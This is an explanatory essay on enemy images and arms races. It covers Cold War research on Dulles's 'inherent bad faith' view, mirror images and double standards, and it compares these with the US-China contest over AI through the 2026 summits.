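# Enemy images of rival powers and arms races, from the Cold War to AI

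## The Cold War arms race and the contest over AI in outline

An enemy image is a stable, simplified picture of another state as hostile, dangerously powerful and untrustworthy. Psychologists and political scientists worked out the idea largely during the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to 1991. They wanted to know whether the two governments were arming in response to each other's weapons or to their own images of each other. A similar argument has since developed about the United States and China over artificial intelligence. He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in the magazine *Wired*.

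Some participants in these arguments think the rival was, or is, a real danger and that governments responded more or less sensibly. Others think officials, soldiers and companies exaggerated the danger, sometimes sincerely and sometimes for gain.

### What makes a build-up a race

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states each build up their forces at least partly because the others do. A state can also enlarge its forces to replace old ships, to fight a war elsewhere, or to win votes by keeping shipyards open. If it would have bought the same missiles whatever its rival did, its purchases are a build-up and not a race, even if the rival was buying missiles in the same years. This makes arms races hard to prove, because nobody can observe what a state would have bought if its rival had acted differently. Historians have to rely on the reasons officials gave at the time, the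 order of events, and spending figures.

The textbook example of an arms race is the naval race between Britain and Germany. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898 with Britain in mind, and Britain built more ships to stay ahead. In 1909 the British government ordered eight battleships instead of the planned four after the Admiralty warned that German yards were speeding up, though they did not build as fast as the Admiralty feared. The race continued until the First World War. Afterwards the victors started a new naval race among themselves, which the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped for a time.

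When a phone maker falls behind, it loses sales, but its customers get a better phone from someone else, and a court can step in if the winner cheated. A state that falls behind in weapons may fear for its territory, and it has no court to go to. AI involves both kinds of competition, since a model that writes advertising copy can also look for security holes in another country's software. He and Heeks find the difference in the vocabulary. "AI race" and "AI competition" can refer to business or prestige. "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" bring in what international relations scholars call securitisation, which means treating a matter as one of national security, with a rival so threatening that exceptional measures become acceptable. "Cold war" also adds military imagery and invites a comparison between China and the Soviet Union.

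Unlike a running race, an arms race has no finish line, and a lead lasts only until the other side catches up. Calling a competition an arms race also does not settle whether any state was wrong to take part. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that many arms races wasted money, damaged relations and made war more likely, but that a state that wants only security can still be right to race, for instance when attack has become easier than defence or when a new technology removes an advantage it used to have.

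The AI race claim is that the United States and China are competing to be first to develop decisive AI, and that one of them will win. Winning requires a finish line, which people who make the claim usually place at or beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. People disagree about whether such a finish line exists and whether China is trying to reach it.

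### Capabilities and intentions

A rival is a threat only if it has both the capability and the intention to do harm. Britain and France have nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, but American planners do not focus on preparing for such an attack.

Military capabilities leave physical traces that rivals can detect. From 1960, American satellites could photograph missile silos and the roads leading to them, and seismographs can record a nuclear test on another continent. Estimates can still be badly wrong, as in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. But better cameras tend to reduce such errors.

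Cameras cannot reveal intentions in the same way. Only a handful of people know them, and those people often have good reason to hide them. Promises of peace are easy to make, so a government would make one whether or not it was planning an attack. Weapons are not much of a guide either, since an armoured division can hold a border or cross it. Intentions can also change in the week a new leader takes office, while a missile force takes a decade to build. Sometimes there may be no definite intention to find, because leaders often decide what they want when the occasion comes up.

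Planners who have given up on reading a rival's intentions often say they will plan against capabilities alone. This is cautious in one way, because a state that waits for proof of hostility may get it too late. But nobody plans against *all* capabilities. An American planner who counts Russian missiles and ignores French ones has already made a judgement about intentions. An enemy image can shape that judgement, and so determine whose weapons planners count.

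With AI, even capabilities are hard to see. After a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Donald Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two, according to the CBS News report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The highest of these estimates is twice the lowest. Analysts can count chips and test the models that companies release, but they cannot use satellites to find a model that a laboratory keeps to itself, which may be its best.

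### The American-Soviet rivalry, 1945 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union were allies against Germany until 1945. They then fell out over the postwar settlement, above all in Poland and Germany. The Soviet army stayed in Eastern Europe, and Moscow put communist governments in power there. In March 1947 President Harry Truman promised American support to governments resisting communist pressure. In June 1948 the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, blocked the roads and railways to western Berlin, and American and British aircraft supplied it for almost a year. Anyone in Washington who saw the Soviet Union as hostile could point to its actions in Eastern Europe and Berlin, while anyone in Moscow who saw the United States as hostile could point to its rebuilding of the western half of Germany, which had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

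For four years only the United States had the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists tested their own on 29 August 1949, years before most American analysts had expected it. The analysts had underestimated Soviet strength, though the best-known American errors about it are overestimates. A few months after the Soviet test, Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. American scientists exploded their first hydrogen device in November 1952, and Soviet scientists tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953.

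On 4 October 1957 Soviet engineers launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket was a version of one they had designed to carry a warhead to the United States, so the launch was a military demonstration as well as a scientific one. It shocked Americans, who were used to thinking of their country as the technical leader, and drew wide attention to talk of a missile gap.

In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. The next year they set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

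Détente, French for "relaxation", was a calmer period from about 1969 to 1979. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles and a treaty that limited defences against them. The arms buildup continued within these limits because engineers could fit several warheads to one missile.

The warhead totals from these decades do not fit a simple pattern of action and reaction. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at about 31,000 warheads and then shrank, although the number on long-range missiles kept rising. The Soviet stockpile grew until 1986, when it reached roughly 40,000. This could reflect a Soviet drive for superiority while the Americans held back, or the delayed response of a country that had started far behind. The totals alone cannot settle the question, because the disagreement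 is about what Soviet leaders intended.

Détente was already failing when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the invasion ended it. Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, sped up a rise in military spending that had begun under Jimmy Carter. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced a research programme on missile defences, many of them to be based in space. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet intelligence officers, meanwhile, had orders to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack.

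Few people expected the changes that followed when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's compliance. A treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in July 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. Most of the warheads still existed when the hostility ended, but American officials had changed their view of what Moscow meant to do with them.

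### The American-Chinese rivalry over AI, 2017 to 2026

China was also an American ally in the Second World War, as the two countries' presidents recalled at their September 2026 summit. After the communist victory of 1949, the two countries fought each other in Korea, and their trade later grew for decades. He and Heeks date the recent turn in American policy to 2011, when the Obama administration announced its "Pivot to Asia" and began to move from economic engagement towards balancing against a rising China. The first Trump administration's National Security Strategy of 2017 named China a "strategic competitor", and the Biden administration largely kept that view.

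In the same year, China's State Council (2017), in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, told the country's ministries and provinces to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. The plan, dated 8 July 2017 and published on 20 July, set targets up to 2030. It came during a private boom in AI. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, described start-ups crowding investors' calendars and adverts for AI-taught English in the Shanghai metro in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). The State Council's text shows that Beijing wanted to lead in AI, but not what it wanted the lead for. A reader in Washington could take the plan as the start of a race, though "first-mover advantage" is a business term and governments use similar language about electric cars.

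On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The US government said it was worried about Chinese military power and cyberattacks. He and Heeks note that Beijing has used the phrase "cold war mentality" to criticise American limits on Chinese firms' access to technology.

On 23 July 2025 the second Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, better known by its subtitle, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In the opening quotation, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and describes this as a national security imperative, one sentence after talking about new industries and better ways to live and work. The quotation thus combines the commercial and military meanings of "race". Trump mentions only "global competitors" there, but Ford (2025), in *White House Releases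 Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary for the legal site Lawfare, identifies the race as one with China.

In 2026 the two governments also began to talk. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The September meeting produced the first definite arrangements of the autumn. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) listed a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which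 incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people's comparison of the channel to the Cold War hotline is therefore generous so far. Trump said on the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Events in November followed a similar pattern. Mint reported in *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that before leaving for Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and listed the aims of the dialogue, which included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice in testing advanced models. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", as the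 Chinese state newspaper Global Times put it in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), found no detail on what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that none of the written statements after the talks included that commitment.

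Vague promises, alongside new chip rules and a vow not to slow down, are what one would expect if each government wants the other to relax first. They might also be the early stage of a real agreement, since the American and Soviet governments took a decade to get from the hotline to limits on missiles.

In both the Cold War and the contest over AI, it is hard to tell how much of a state's behavior is a response to its rival's actions and how much comes from its image of that rival as an enemy. Soviet troops did occupy half of Europe, and the Chinese army is trying to use AI to fight faster. But Americans also prepared to meet a missile gap that did not exist. The American chip controls of 2022 might have been a response to what China's military was doing, or a government already sure of China's hostility might have imposed them on much thinner evidence. Most such decisions probably involve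 some of each.

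## What an enemy image is and how it survives contrary evidence

A government's picture of its rivals is worth studying because the government acts on it. The economist Boulding (1959) argued more generally in *National Images and International Systems* that leaders respond to their image of a situation rather than the facts. A foreign minister forms an image from embassy reports, speeches, troop counts and memories of the last war, then chooses among the options that the image contains.

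The mathematician Lewis Richardson had described arms races with equations in which one nation's hostility grows with the other's. Boulding revised this theory by pointing out that each nation responds to its *image* of the other's hostility. A state can therefore arm against hostility that does not exist, or fail to respond to hostility that does.

Boulding thought leaders absorb these images along with everyone else, rather than simply inventing them and handing them down. People form their sense of nationality in childhood, mostly within the family, so in an old nation the president and the voter start with much the same picture. Schools and propaganda ministries mostly reinforce it, and images that a government tries to impose from scratch are fragile. Boulding gave no data for this argument, but if he was right, officials later accused of whipping up fear of a rival may have believed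 what they said.

Two of Boulding's dimensions matter most here: friendliness or hostility, and strength or weakness. Boulding's grid scores each nation's feeling towards every other nation from −5 to 5. The two scores for a pair of nations usually roughly match, though one state can be friendly to another that is hostile to it. The regular exception is that most nations think their enemies are more hostile to them than they are to their enemies. The scores can also change quickly. When Boulding was writing, Americans counted Germany and Japan as friends and Russia as the great enemy, the reverse of their view less than twenty years earlier. A theory of why enemy images last therefore also has to allow for their sudden collapse.

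### The parts of the image

Later researchers divided the enemy image more finely, into beliefs about four things: the rival's aims, its power, how its leaders make decisions, and whether its promises can be trusted. Someone who holds the full enemy image believes that the rival has evil, unlimited aims and about as much power as their own country. They also believe that its leaders are capable of long, complicated plots and that its promises are worthless.

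An enemy image is harder to disprove when it depicts the rival government as a single cunning planner. Such a planner has no quarrelling factions and makes no blunders, so every odd event must be a move in its plan. Someone who saw Moscow this way would find it hard to believe that air defence officers, working at night, shot down the Korean airliner in 1983 by mistake.

Ghosn and Bayram (2025), in *The cost of dehumanization*, describe a stereotype as a frozen, oversimplified picture of what a group's members are like, such as the idea that French people are rude. Someone can believe that without supporting a military buildup. An enemy image is a negative stereotype in which the other group is also seen as a threat.

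Dehumanization goes further and denies the people on the other side ordinary human traits and rights. The two often occur together, as when Hutu extremists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches, but not always. Argentina and Britain regarded each other as enemies during the 1982 Falklands War, yet neither government dehumanized the other. However, the German chapter *Feindbilder* ("enemy images") includes dehumanization among the typical features of a pronounced enemy image, along with negative evaluation, blame and the belief that one side's gain is the other's loss.

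The hardest distinction is between an enemy image and a correct judgement that a state is hostile. Some definitions draw it by assuming that enemy images are wrong. *Feindbilder* treats them as prejudices, distinct from real enemies, and Ghosn and Bayram's definition includes exaggeration. Under such definitions, nobody can have an enemy image of a state that really is as bad as they think, so calling a view an enemy image already assumes what one wanted to find out. It seems better to define the image by its form, as a stable and simplified picture, and to leave open whether it is true. A Pole who thought in August 1939 that the German government was aggressive, powerful and treacherous was right. The difference between a judgement and a fixed image shows up later, in how a person responds to news that does not fit.

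### What Holsti found in Dulles's speeches

John Foster Dulles was US Secretary of State under President Dwight Eisenhower from 1953 to 1959. In 1962, the political scientist Ole Holsti published a study of Dulles's view of the Soviet Union. Holsti coded and counted public statements, the method Boulding had thought most promising.

Holsti collected all of Dulles's publicly available statements as secretary, a total of 434 documents that included testimony to Congress, press conferences and speeches. They contained 3,584 assertions that evaluated the Soviet Union. Holsti sorted these onto four scales: 2,246 were about how hostile Soviet policy was, 732 about how strong Soviet capabilities were, 290 about how successful Soviet policy was, and 316 about how good or bad the Soviet Union was in general.

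Holsti then compared how the scales moved from one half-year to the next. When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also described the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. Both correlations were above 0.7, where 1 would mean that two scales moved exactly in step and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation between hostility and general goodness was close to zero. So Dulles noticed when Soviet behaviour improved, but he attributed the improvement to Soviet difficulties and did not change his opinion of the Soviet character.

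In 1955, for example, the Soviet government agreed to withdraw its troops from Austria, and Dulles took this as a sign that Soviet policy towards Western Europe had failed. In May 1956 the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. When a journalist asked Dulles whether he would prefer those men to stay in the army, he treated the cut as a reason for worry, answering that he would rather have them on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

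Ullrich's archival study *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56* (2014) traces some of this certainty to Stalin's *Problems of Leninism*. Dulles owned four copies, for the office, the house, the bedside and travelling, and compared the book to Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as a master plan. Communist doctrine allowed for tactical retreats, so Dulles could take a Soviet retreat as evidence that the leaders were still following it. Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Moscow and a specialist on the Soviet Union, told Dulles that the doctrine had little to do with how the new leaders behaved, but Dulles was not receptive.

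Holsti's material is all public, which is an obvious weakness. Dulles had reasons to sound unyielding in front of allies who were supposed to be rearming and a Congress in which Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for communists. In a later study, from 1970, Holsti listed 41 beliefs that guided Dulles, including the belief that fear unites people more easily than hope. Someone who believes that might publicly call a concession a trick, whatever he privately thought of it.

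Archival evidence partly resolves this worry. Ullrich finds that most policymakers in the administration, not only Dulles in his speeches, rejected the signs of change after Stalin died in March 1953. Domestic politics and the allies played a role, but Ullrich judges that the main cause was a settled belief that the new leaders were still Stalinists. Public words and private beliefs therefore seem to have agreed from 1953 to 1955. They diverged in 1956, when Dulles came to think that the Soviet Union was changing for the better but said so only in private. His speeches after that are weaker evidence of what he believed.

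### How the inherent bad faith model works

Holsti called Dulles's way of reading the Soviet Union the inherent bad faith model. It assumes that the rival is hostile by nature. An observer who believes this attributes the rival's hostile acts to its nature, but has to explain its friendly acts by circumstances. The observer can always interpret a friendly act as a trick to make the other side lower its guard, or as a sign that the rival was too weak to do anything else.

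Each explanation also implies a policy. If the concession is a trick, the observer should stay on guard. If it comes from weakness, the pressure is working and should continue. Either way the observer gives nothing in return. The rival may well then go back to its old behaviour, as the observer's belief predicted. Arguments of this kind are also called *self-sealing*, a term from *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles*, which analyses Dulles's public statements on Soviet peace proposals, disarmament and brinkmanship. It describes the pattern as a habit of crediting good outcomes to one's own efforts and bad ones to forces beyond one's control.

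The model can go wrong in its estimate of how readily a hostile state would make a conciliatory move. Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that a rival is hostile, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the rival then pulls back some troops. If a hostile state is half as likely to do this as a peaceful one, the odds should halve to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 per cent. After four such withdrawals they should be about 0.56 to 1, and the official should think the rival is probably not hostile. But if the official thinks a hostile state would withdraw troops just as readily as a peaceful one, as a trick or out of weakness, the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many times the rival withdraws.

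The second calculation is logical. Its result depends on the estimate of what a hostile state would do, and for some acts the pessimistic estimate is reasonable. A hostile state would make speeches about peace as readily as any other, but it is much less likely to give up territory that it could have kept. Under the bad faith model, the speech and the territory are treated alike, so no act can count as evidence of good intentions, however much a state gives up.

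### Why the image may be true all the same

People who fit new evidence into what they already believe about a rival can still be right about that rival, as the political scientist Jervis (1968) showed in *Hypotheses on Misperception*. In the 1930s, Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both fitted each ambiguous report about Germany into their existing beliefs. Churchill was right about Hitler, but his method was no better than Chamberlain's, because he did not consider with an open mind whether the supporters of appeasement could explain each German move better.

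Jervis had a more general defence of fitting facts to beliefs. A scientist who gave up a theory at every awkward observation would make no progress. The habit sometimes leads to mistakes, as when the astronomer Lalande saw what looked like a star that had moved in 1795. Because he knew that stars do not do that, he crossed out the first observation and missed the planet Neptune. But most odd observations are errors. Evidence about another state's intentions is less reliable than evidence about stars, because the other state may be trying to deceive. Jervis compared interpreting it to looking with one eye at a ball that could be a golf ball close by or a basketball further off.

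Jervis therefore objected when psychologists treated Western distrust of Soviet proposals as a mental quirk. Charles Osgood had described how people in the West came to distrust a man or a plan once the Soviets praised it. He called this "psycho-logic", meaning emotional consistency in place of reasoning. Jervis answered that anyone who believes the Russians are aggressive has a perfectly logical reason to distrust what they praise.

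Still, Jervis thought that scholars and decision-makers hold on to established views for too long more often than they drop them too early. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the colours reversed. People took longer to recognise these than normal cards, and at first often mistook them for normal ones.

Someone who holds an image of a rival that evidence cannot change may be right, but only by luck, and has no means of noticing when the rival changes. The Eisenhower administration took about three years to recognize that the Soviet leadership had changed. Ullrich compares the administration's beliefs to a dam, with evidence of change rising behind it until the Soviet Communist Party's congress of February 1956, where the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin in a secret speech. By the end of that year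 Eisenhower and Dulles no longer regarded the Soviet leaders as Stalinists.

This fits another of Jervis's hypotheses, that people absorb contrary information into an old image more easily when it arrives bit by bit, since each piece is small enough to explain away. Ullrich reads the hypothesis as the opposite claim, that people reject information that comes all at once, but the dam and the speech fit Jervis's version better. Dulles's image was therefore not strictly unfalsifiable, since it gave way when the evidence was large and came all at once.

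Historians disagree about whether the delay did any harm. Some think Eisenhower missed a chance by not meeting the new Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, in 1953. Others think a meeting would have achieved little and might have weakened Western Europe's willingness to rearm.

### Image theory

Studying enemies alone reveals little about enemy images. People may hold simplified images of all foreign countries, and the enemy may just be the one researchers focused on during the Cold War. Herrmann and Fischerkeller (1995) made this criticism of earlier psychological work in *Beyond the enemy image and spiral model*. They proposed four further types of image, each of which should lead to its own kind of policy. They applied the scheme to relations between states across the Persian Gulf from 1977 to 1990 and argued that it helped to explain otherwise puzzling behaviour.

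In image theory, people's image of another country depends on whether they see it as a threat or an opportunity, how strong they think it is, and how they rank its culture against their own. Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997) tested four of the resulting image types in *Images in International Relations*.

| Image | Threat or opportunity | Power, as seen by the holder | Culture, as seen by the holder |
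|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Threat | About equal | About equal |
| Ally | Chance of mutual gain | About equal | About equal |
| Colony | Chance to exploit | Weaker | Lower |
| Degenerate | Chance to exploit | Equal or stronger | Decadent, lacking will |

Hitler's contempt for the British and French leaders after the Munich conference of 1938 comes close to the last type. They had the armies, but he thought they lacked the nerve to use them. A picture of a rival can therefore be dangerous without being an enemy image, because underrating a rival's will to fight can lead to war just as overrating its hostility can.

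In their three-part experiment, Herrmann and colleagues tested whether the components of each image went together, whether the overall image affected how people took in and interpreted new information, and whether people's choice of policy followed from what they believed and felt about the country. Three of the four images were unified schemata, meaning mental structures in which one part brings the others to mind, and people with no experience of foreign affairs used them as well. This is roughly what one would expect from Holsti's reading of Dulles. Someone who learns that a state is strong and threatening may assume its leaders are cunning without being told so.

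When people held an enemy image of a rival, their feelings and beliefs together predicted which policy they chose. Better intelligence estimates may therefore not be enough to correct an enemy image, because they address beliefs rather than feelings. Two officials could agree on every fact about a rival and still favor different policies because one is angrier or more afraid.

### Double standards and the price of strong words

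In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published a study showing that American students judged the same act differently depending on which country was said to have done it. He gave them a list of fifty things that both the American and the Soviet governments had done, some friendly and some warlike, with only the name of the country changed. The students rated 45 of the 50 acts more favourably when the list named the United States, and the difference was statistically significant for 30 of the 50. Chance alone would have produced two or three significant differences.

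Jervis's objection applies here too. A student who believes that American missile bases exist to deter an attack and Soviet ones to prepare one is consistent in rating them differently. Oskamp's result shows that the students' beliefs about the two countries affected their ratings, but it cannot show that those beliefs were false. It does rule out an explanation the students might have given, that they judged each act on its own and used those judgements to decide which country was more peaceful.

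People also judge proposals partly by who makes them. Ghosn and Bayram describe a 1990 study in which Americans liked a disarmament plan more, and thought it better for their country, when told it was Reagan's than when told it was Gorbachev's. Israelis and Palestinians rated a peace plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. In negotiations, an offer may therefore lose value because a rival made it.

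Ghosn and Bayram's own experiment concerned a politician who has to take back harsh words. In October and November 2018 they recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov and analysed the answers of 908. Everyone read about the threat from the terrorist group ISIS and then a fictional news item in which the top US general and the head of the CIA said that defeating ISIS in Syria required cooperation with Iran. Everyone then read about a Senator Ramsey, who had opposed cooperating with Iran but changed his mind after a briefing.

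For half of the respondents, the senator had earlier said only that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. For the other half, he had said that a "messianic apocalyptic cult" ran Iran and that an agreement with it was like an agreement with the devil. The researchers also described him as a Republican to some respondents and a Democrat to others. Respondents then rated their support for cooperation from 1 to 4.

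When the senator was a Republican, average support was 2.85 if his earlier words had been plain and 2.45 if he had talked of cults and devils. In the researchers' model, the predicted share of people strongly in favour fell from 20 to 9 per cent, and the share strongly against rose from 7 to 16. The effect was weaker for a Democratic senator. Ghosn and Bayram mostly compare him with the plain-spoken Republican, which makes his harsh words look more damaging than they were. Comparing him with a plain-spoken Democrat, using the published coefficients, gives an effect of about 0.32, against 0.88 for the Republican. With standard errors near 0.18, it is hard to be sure that the Democrat's words mattered at all.

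Ghosn and Bayram conclude that dehumanizing images are "sticky" and tie politicians' hands. Their evidence of some constraint is good, at least among Republicans. It is less clear that dehumanization is the cause, because in the same harsh statement the senator also said that Iran wanted to take over the Middle East and would not keep an agreement. Those claims belong to the ordinary enemy image, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the devil image. The constraint was also fairly weak, since 64 per cent of people across all four groups supported or strongly supported working with Iran.

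### From images to arms races

Many Cold War writers moved quickly from evidence about individuals, such as students' ratings of a missile base, to claims about arms races, though the two are far apart. According to the preamble to UNESCO's 1945 constitution, wars begin in the minds of men, and much later writing assumed that arms races do too, as a direct result of enemy images. Critics objected that nobody had proved this. In 1968 Jervis made a similar complaint about theorists who explained the Cold War as a spiral of misperception, including, to a lesser extent, Boulding. He said they gave few historical cases that their theory explained well and moved too easily from individuals to states.

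It is hard to prove that enemy images drive arms races, because one would have to show that the hostile image came before the weapons and that the rival's own conduct did not cause both. Soviet troops in Eastern Europe could have produced both the American image of the Soviet Union and the American build-up, in which case the image was little more than an accurate description. A decision to rearm can also produce the image. A government that has decided to rearm for other reasons needs its voters to be afraid, and Dulles's belief that fear unites people suggests how readily it might frighten them.

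The experiments can separate cause from effect, because the researchers decide who reads what. But the participants were students or members of the public who had nothing at stake in their answers. Leaders have expert advisers and secret intelligence, and they can meet their rivals in person. Ghosn and Bayram expect enemy images to be weaker among leaders because of the secret intelligence, but they did not test this. Dulles's case gives reason to doubt it, since he had Bohlen to advise him and all the secret reports he wanted, yet he relied on a book by Stalin.

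Voters' enemy images can also affect policy when leaders do not share them, because a president who wants an agreement may expect to lose votes by signing it. But a determined leader can often shift the limits that public opinion sets. Reagan signed a missile treaty with the Soviet Union less than five years after calling it an evil empire.

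## Mirror images, the security dilemma and the question of who is really hostile

Dulles and the students in Oskamp's study were Americans looking at the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1960, Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Moscow-born American psychologist, went there to find out whether Soviet citizens had an enemy image of their own. He spoke Russian, travelled without a guide and struck up conversations with strangers in parks, trains and restaurants. Relations were strained because Soviet missiles had brought down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals that May.

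In his 1961 report, Bronfenbrenner described a slow and unwelcome realisation that the people he met saw America much as Americans saw the Soviet Union. He called this the mirror image and described it under five headings.

| Belief about the rival | What Americans said of the Soviet Union | What Soviet citizens said of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| They are the aggressors | Look at Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Berlin | Look at the bases around our borders |
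| Their government exploits and deludes its people | A small party elite controls the press and puts one party on the ballot | Financiers and generals control the press and choose both candidates |
| Their people do not really support the regime | Most Russians would prefer our system | Most Americans want peace, and would choose communism if they knew it |
| They cannot be trusted | They are probably testing bombs in secret | They want inspections so that they can spy |
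| Their policy verges on madness | They risked a world war over Berlin | They risked a world war by sending the U-2 |

Talking to strangers in a police state is a weak way to measure opinion. American guides later had the same difficulty at an exhibition that toured the Soviet Union. According to a State Department record of their conversations, visitors were not always candid, the more politically active ones were likelier to start talking, and nobody had used a structured interview. The same limits apply to Bronfenbrenner's conversations. He may have heard the official line instead of private opinion, though anyone trying to predict Soviet policy needed to know the official line too.

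The two pictures can match and still be partly true. The United States did have bases near the Soviet border, and Soviet tanks had crushed the Hungarian rising of 1956. Some entries in the table are also more accurate than others. Soviet ballots did offer only one party, but no clique of financiers chose both John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon. The table shows that citizens of either country could sincerely feel threatened, so the feeling was poor evidence of which country was threatening the other.

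Bronfenbrenner also told a story about American schoolchildren looking at photographs of Soviet roads lined with young trees. One child thought the Russians had planted them so that people could not see beyond the road, and another thought they had done it to make work for prisoners. The children said that American roads had trees to give shade.

More than twenty years later, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) commissioned a comparison of the two governments' views, *Perceived Images* (Frei, 1986). It applied the same checklist of topics to Soviet and American official documents from the previous five years and filled the gaps with interviews in Moscow and Washington. The institute's director summed up the results as a "confrontation of irreconcilable views". Mirror images should produce such a confrontation, because two governments that each claim to be the peaceful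 one cannot both accept the other's account.

Frei acknowledged that his method was limited because official documents record only what governments declared, and he thought there was much more room for co-operation in practice than the declarations suggested. He also noted that views had become more co-operative in the early 1970s and more competitive again by the early 1980s.

### Why the Soviet picture stayed hostile

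The Soviet image of America mattered to Americans because, as Schwartz (1980) pointed out, much of what the Kremlin attempted depended on how it expected the United States to behave. If Soviet leaders expected attack or trickery whatever Washington did, the United States would gain nothing from restraint.

Stalin came close to expecting exactly that. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) quotes a historian's summary of Stalin's letters to his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the autumn of 1945: the British and Americans were hostile and deceitful and understood only strength. This is the inherent bad faith model, applied to the West several years before Dulles took office. The image of a hostile West was also useful to Stalin, because foreign enemies justified his absolute power and the party's control of everything else, and contact with Westerners might have shown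 Soviet citizens how much better people lived abroad.

The hostile picture still had defenders after Stalin died. The political scientist James Richter argued in 1992 that domestic politics in both countries helped keep the Cold War going after the circumstances that produced it had changed. Soviet leaders had no contested elections to win, but they needed the support of party officials, generals and the managers of heavy industry, and a rival could accuse them of being soft on the West.

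In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the destruction of world civilisation. Other leaders, including Khrushchev, objected because this contradicted the doctrine that capitalism would perish and socialism would survive. Within weeks Malenkov had gone back to the doctrine, and early the next year he lost his post. Khrushchev then told the party congress of 1956 that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable. He could say so safely because he had already beaten Malenkov, who had said something similar. An American reading Soviet speeches in 1954 would have seen a moderate statement followed by a retreat, and could easily have concluded that the moderation had been a trick.

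### Assuming that the rival thinks as we do

A mirror image exists when two populations hold the same hostile picture of each other, which researchers can check by asking both. Mirror-imaging is an analyst's mistake of assuming that a rival thinks and plans as the analyst's own side does. Either can occur without the other. An American who believed that the Soviet Union wanted to rule the world might still have assumed that it would choose the same kinds of weapons as the United States.

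American forecasts in the 1950s contained this combination. In the middle of the decade, intelligence estimates predicted that by about 1960 the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers able to reach the United States. It built fewer than two hundred. The analysts had seen a few new aircraft and some large factories, and the US Air Force, which was building a huge bomber fleet, found it natural that a hostile power with the factories would do the same. The Soviet government spent its money elsewhere, mainly on missiles. Analysts then wrongly expected a rush to build missiles that could hit American cities. The Soviet Union deployed only a handful of its first long-range type and built hundreds of shorter-range ones to aim at Western Europe, a sensible priority for a country that Germany had invaded in both world wars.

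Here mirror-imaging made the rival look stronger, but it can also make a rival look safer. On 19 September 1962, when the first missiles had already reached Cuba, American intelligence agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles there, largely because the risk seemed greater than any Moscow had accepted before. Most people in Washington would have thought it too risky.

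Conservative critics of détente thought this second kind of error had crippled American policy. In *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Baroch (1982) blamed the failure on a habit of judging Soviet aims by the standards of ordinary Western states. (This report calls that habit mirror-imaging.) Baroch saw the Soviet Union as the instrument of a party whose doctrine required it to replace every other system, rather than as a great power with great-power interests, and thought Westerners only imagined the symmetry between the superpowers.

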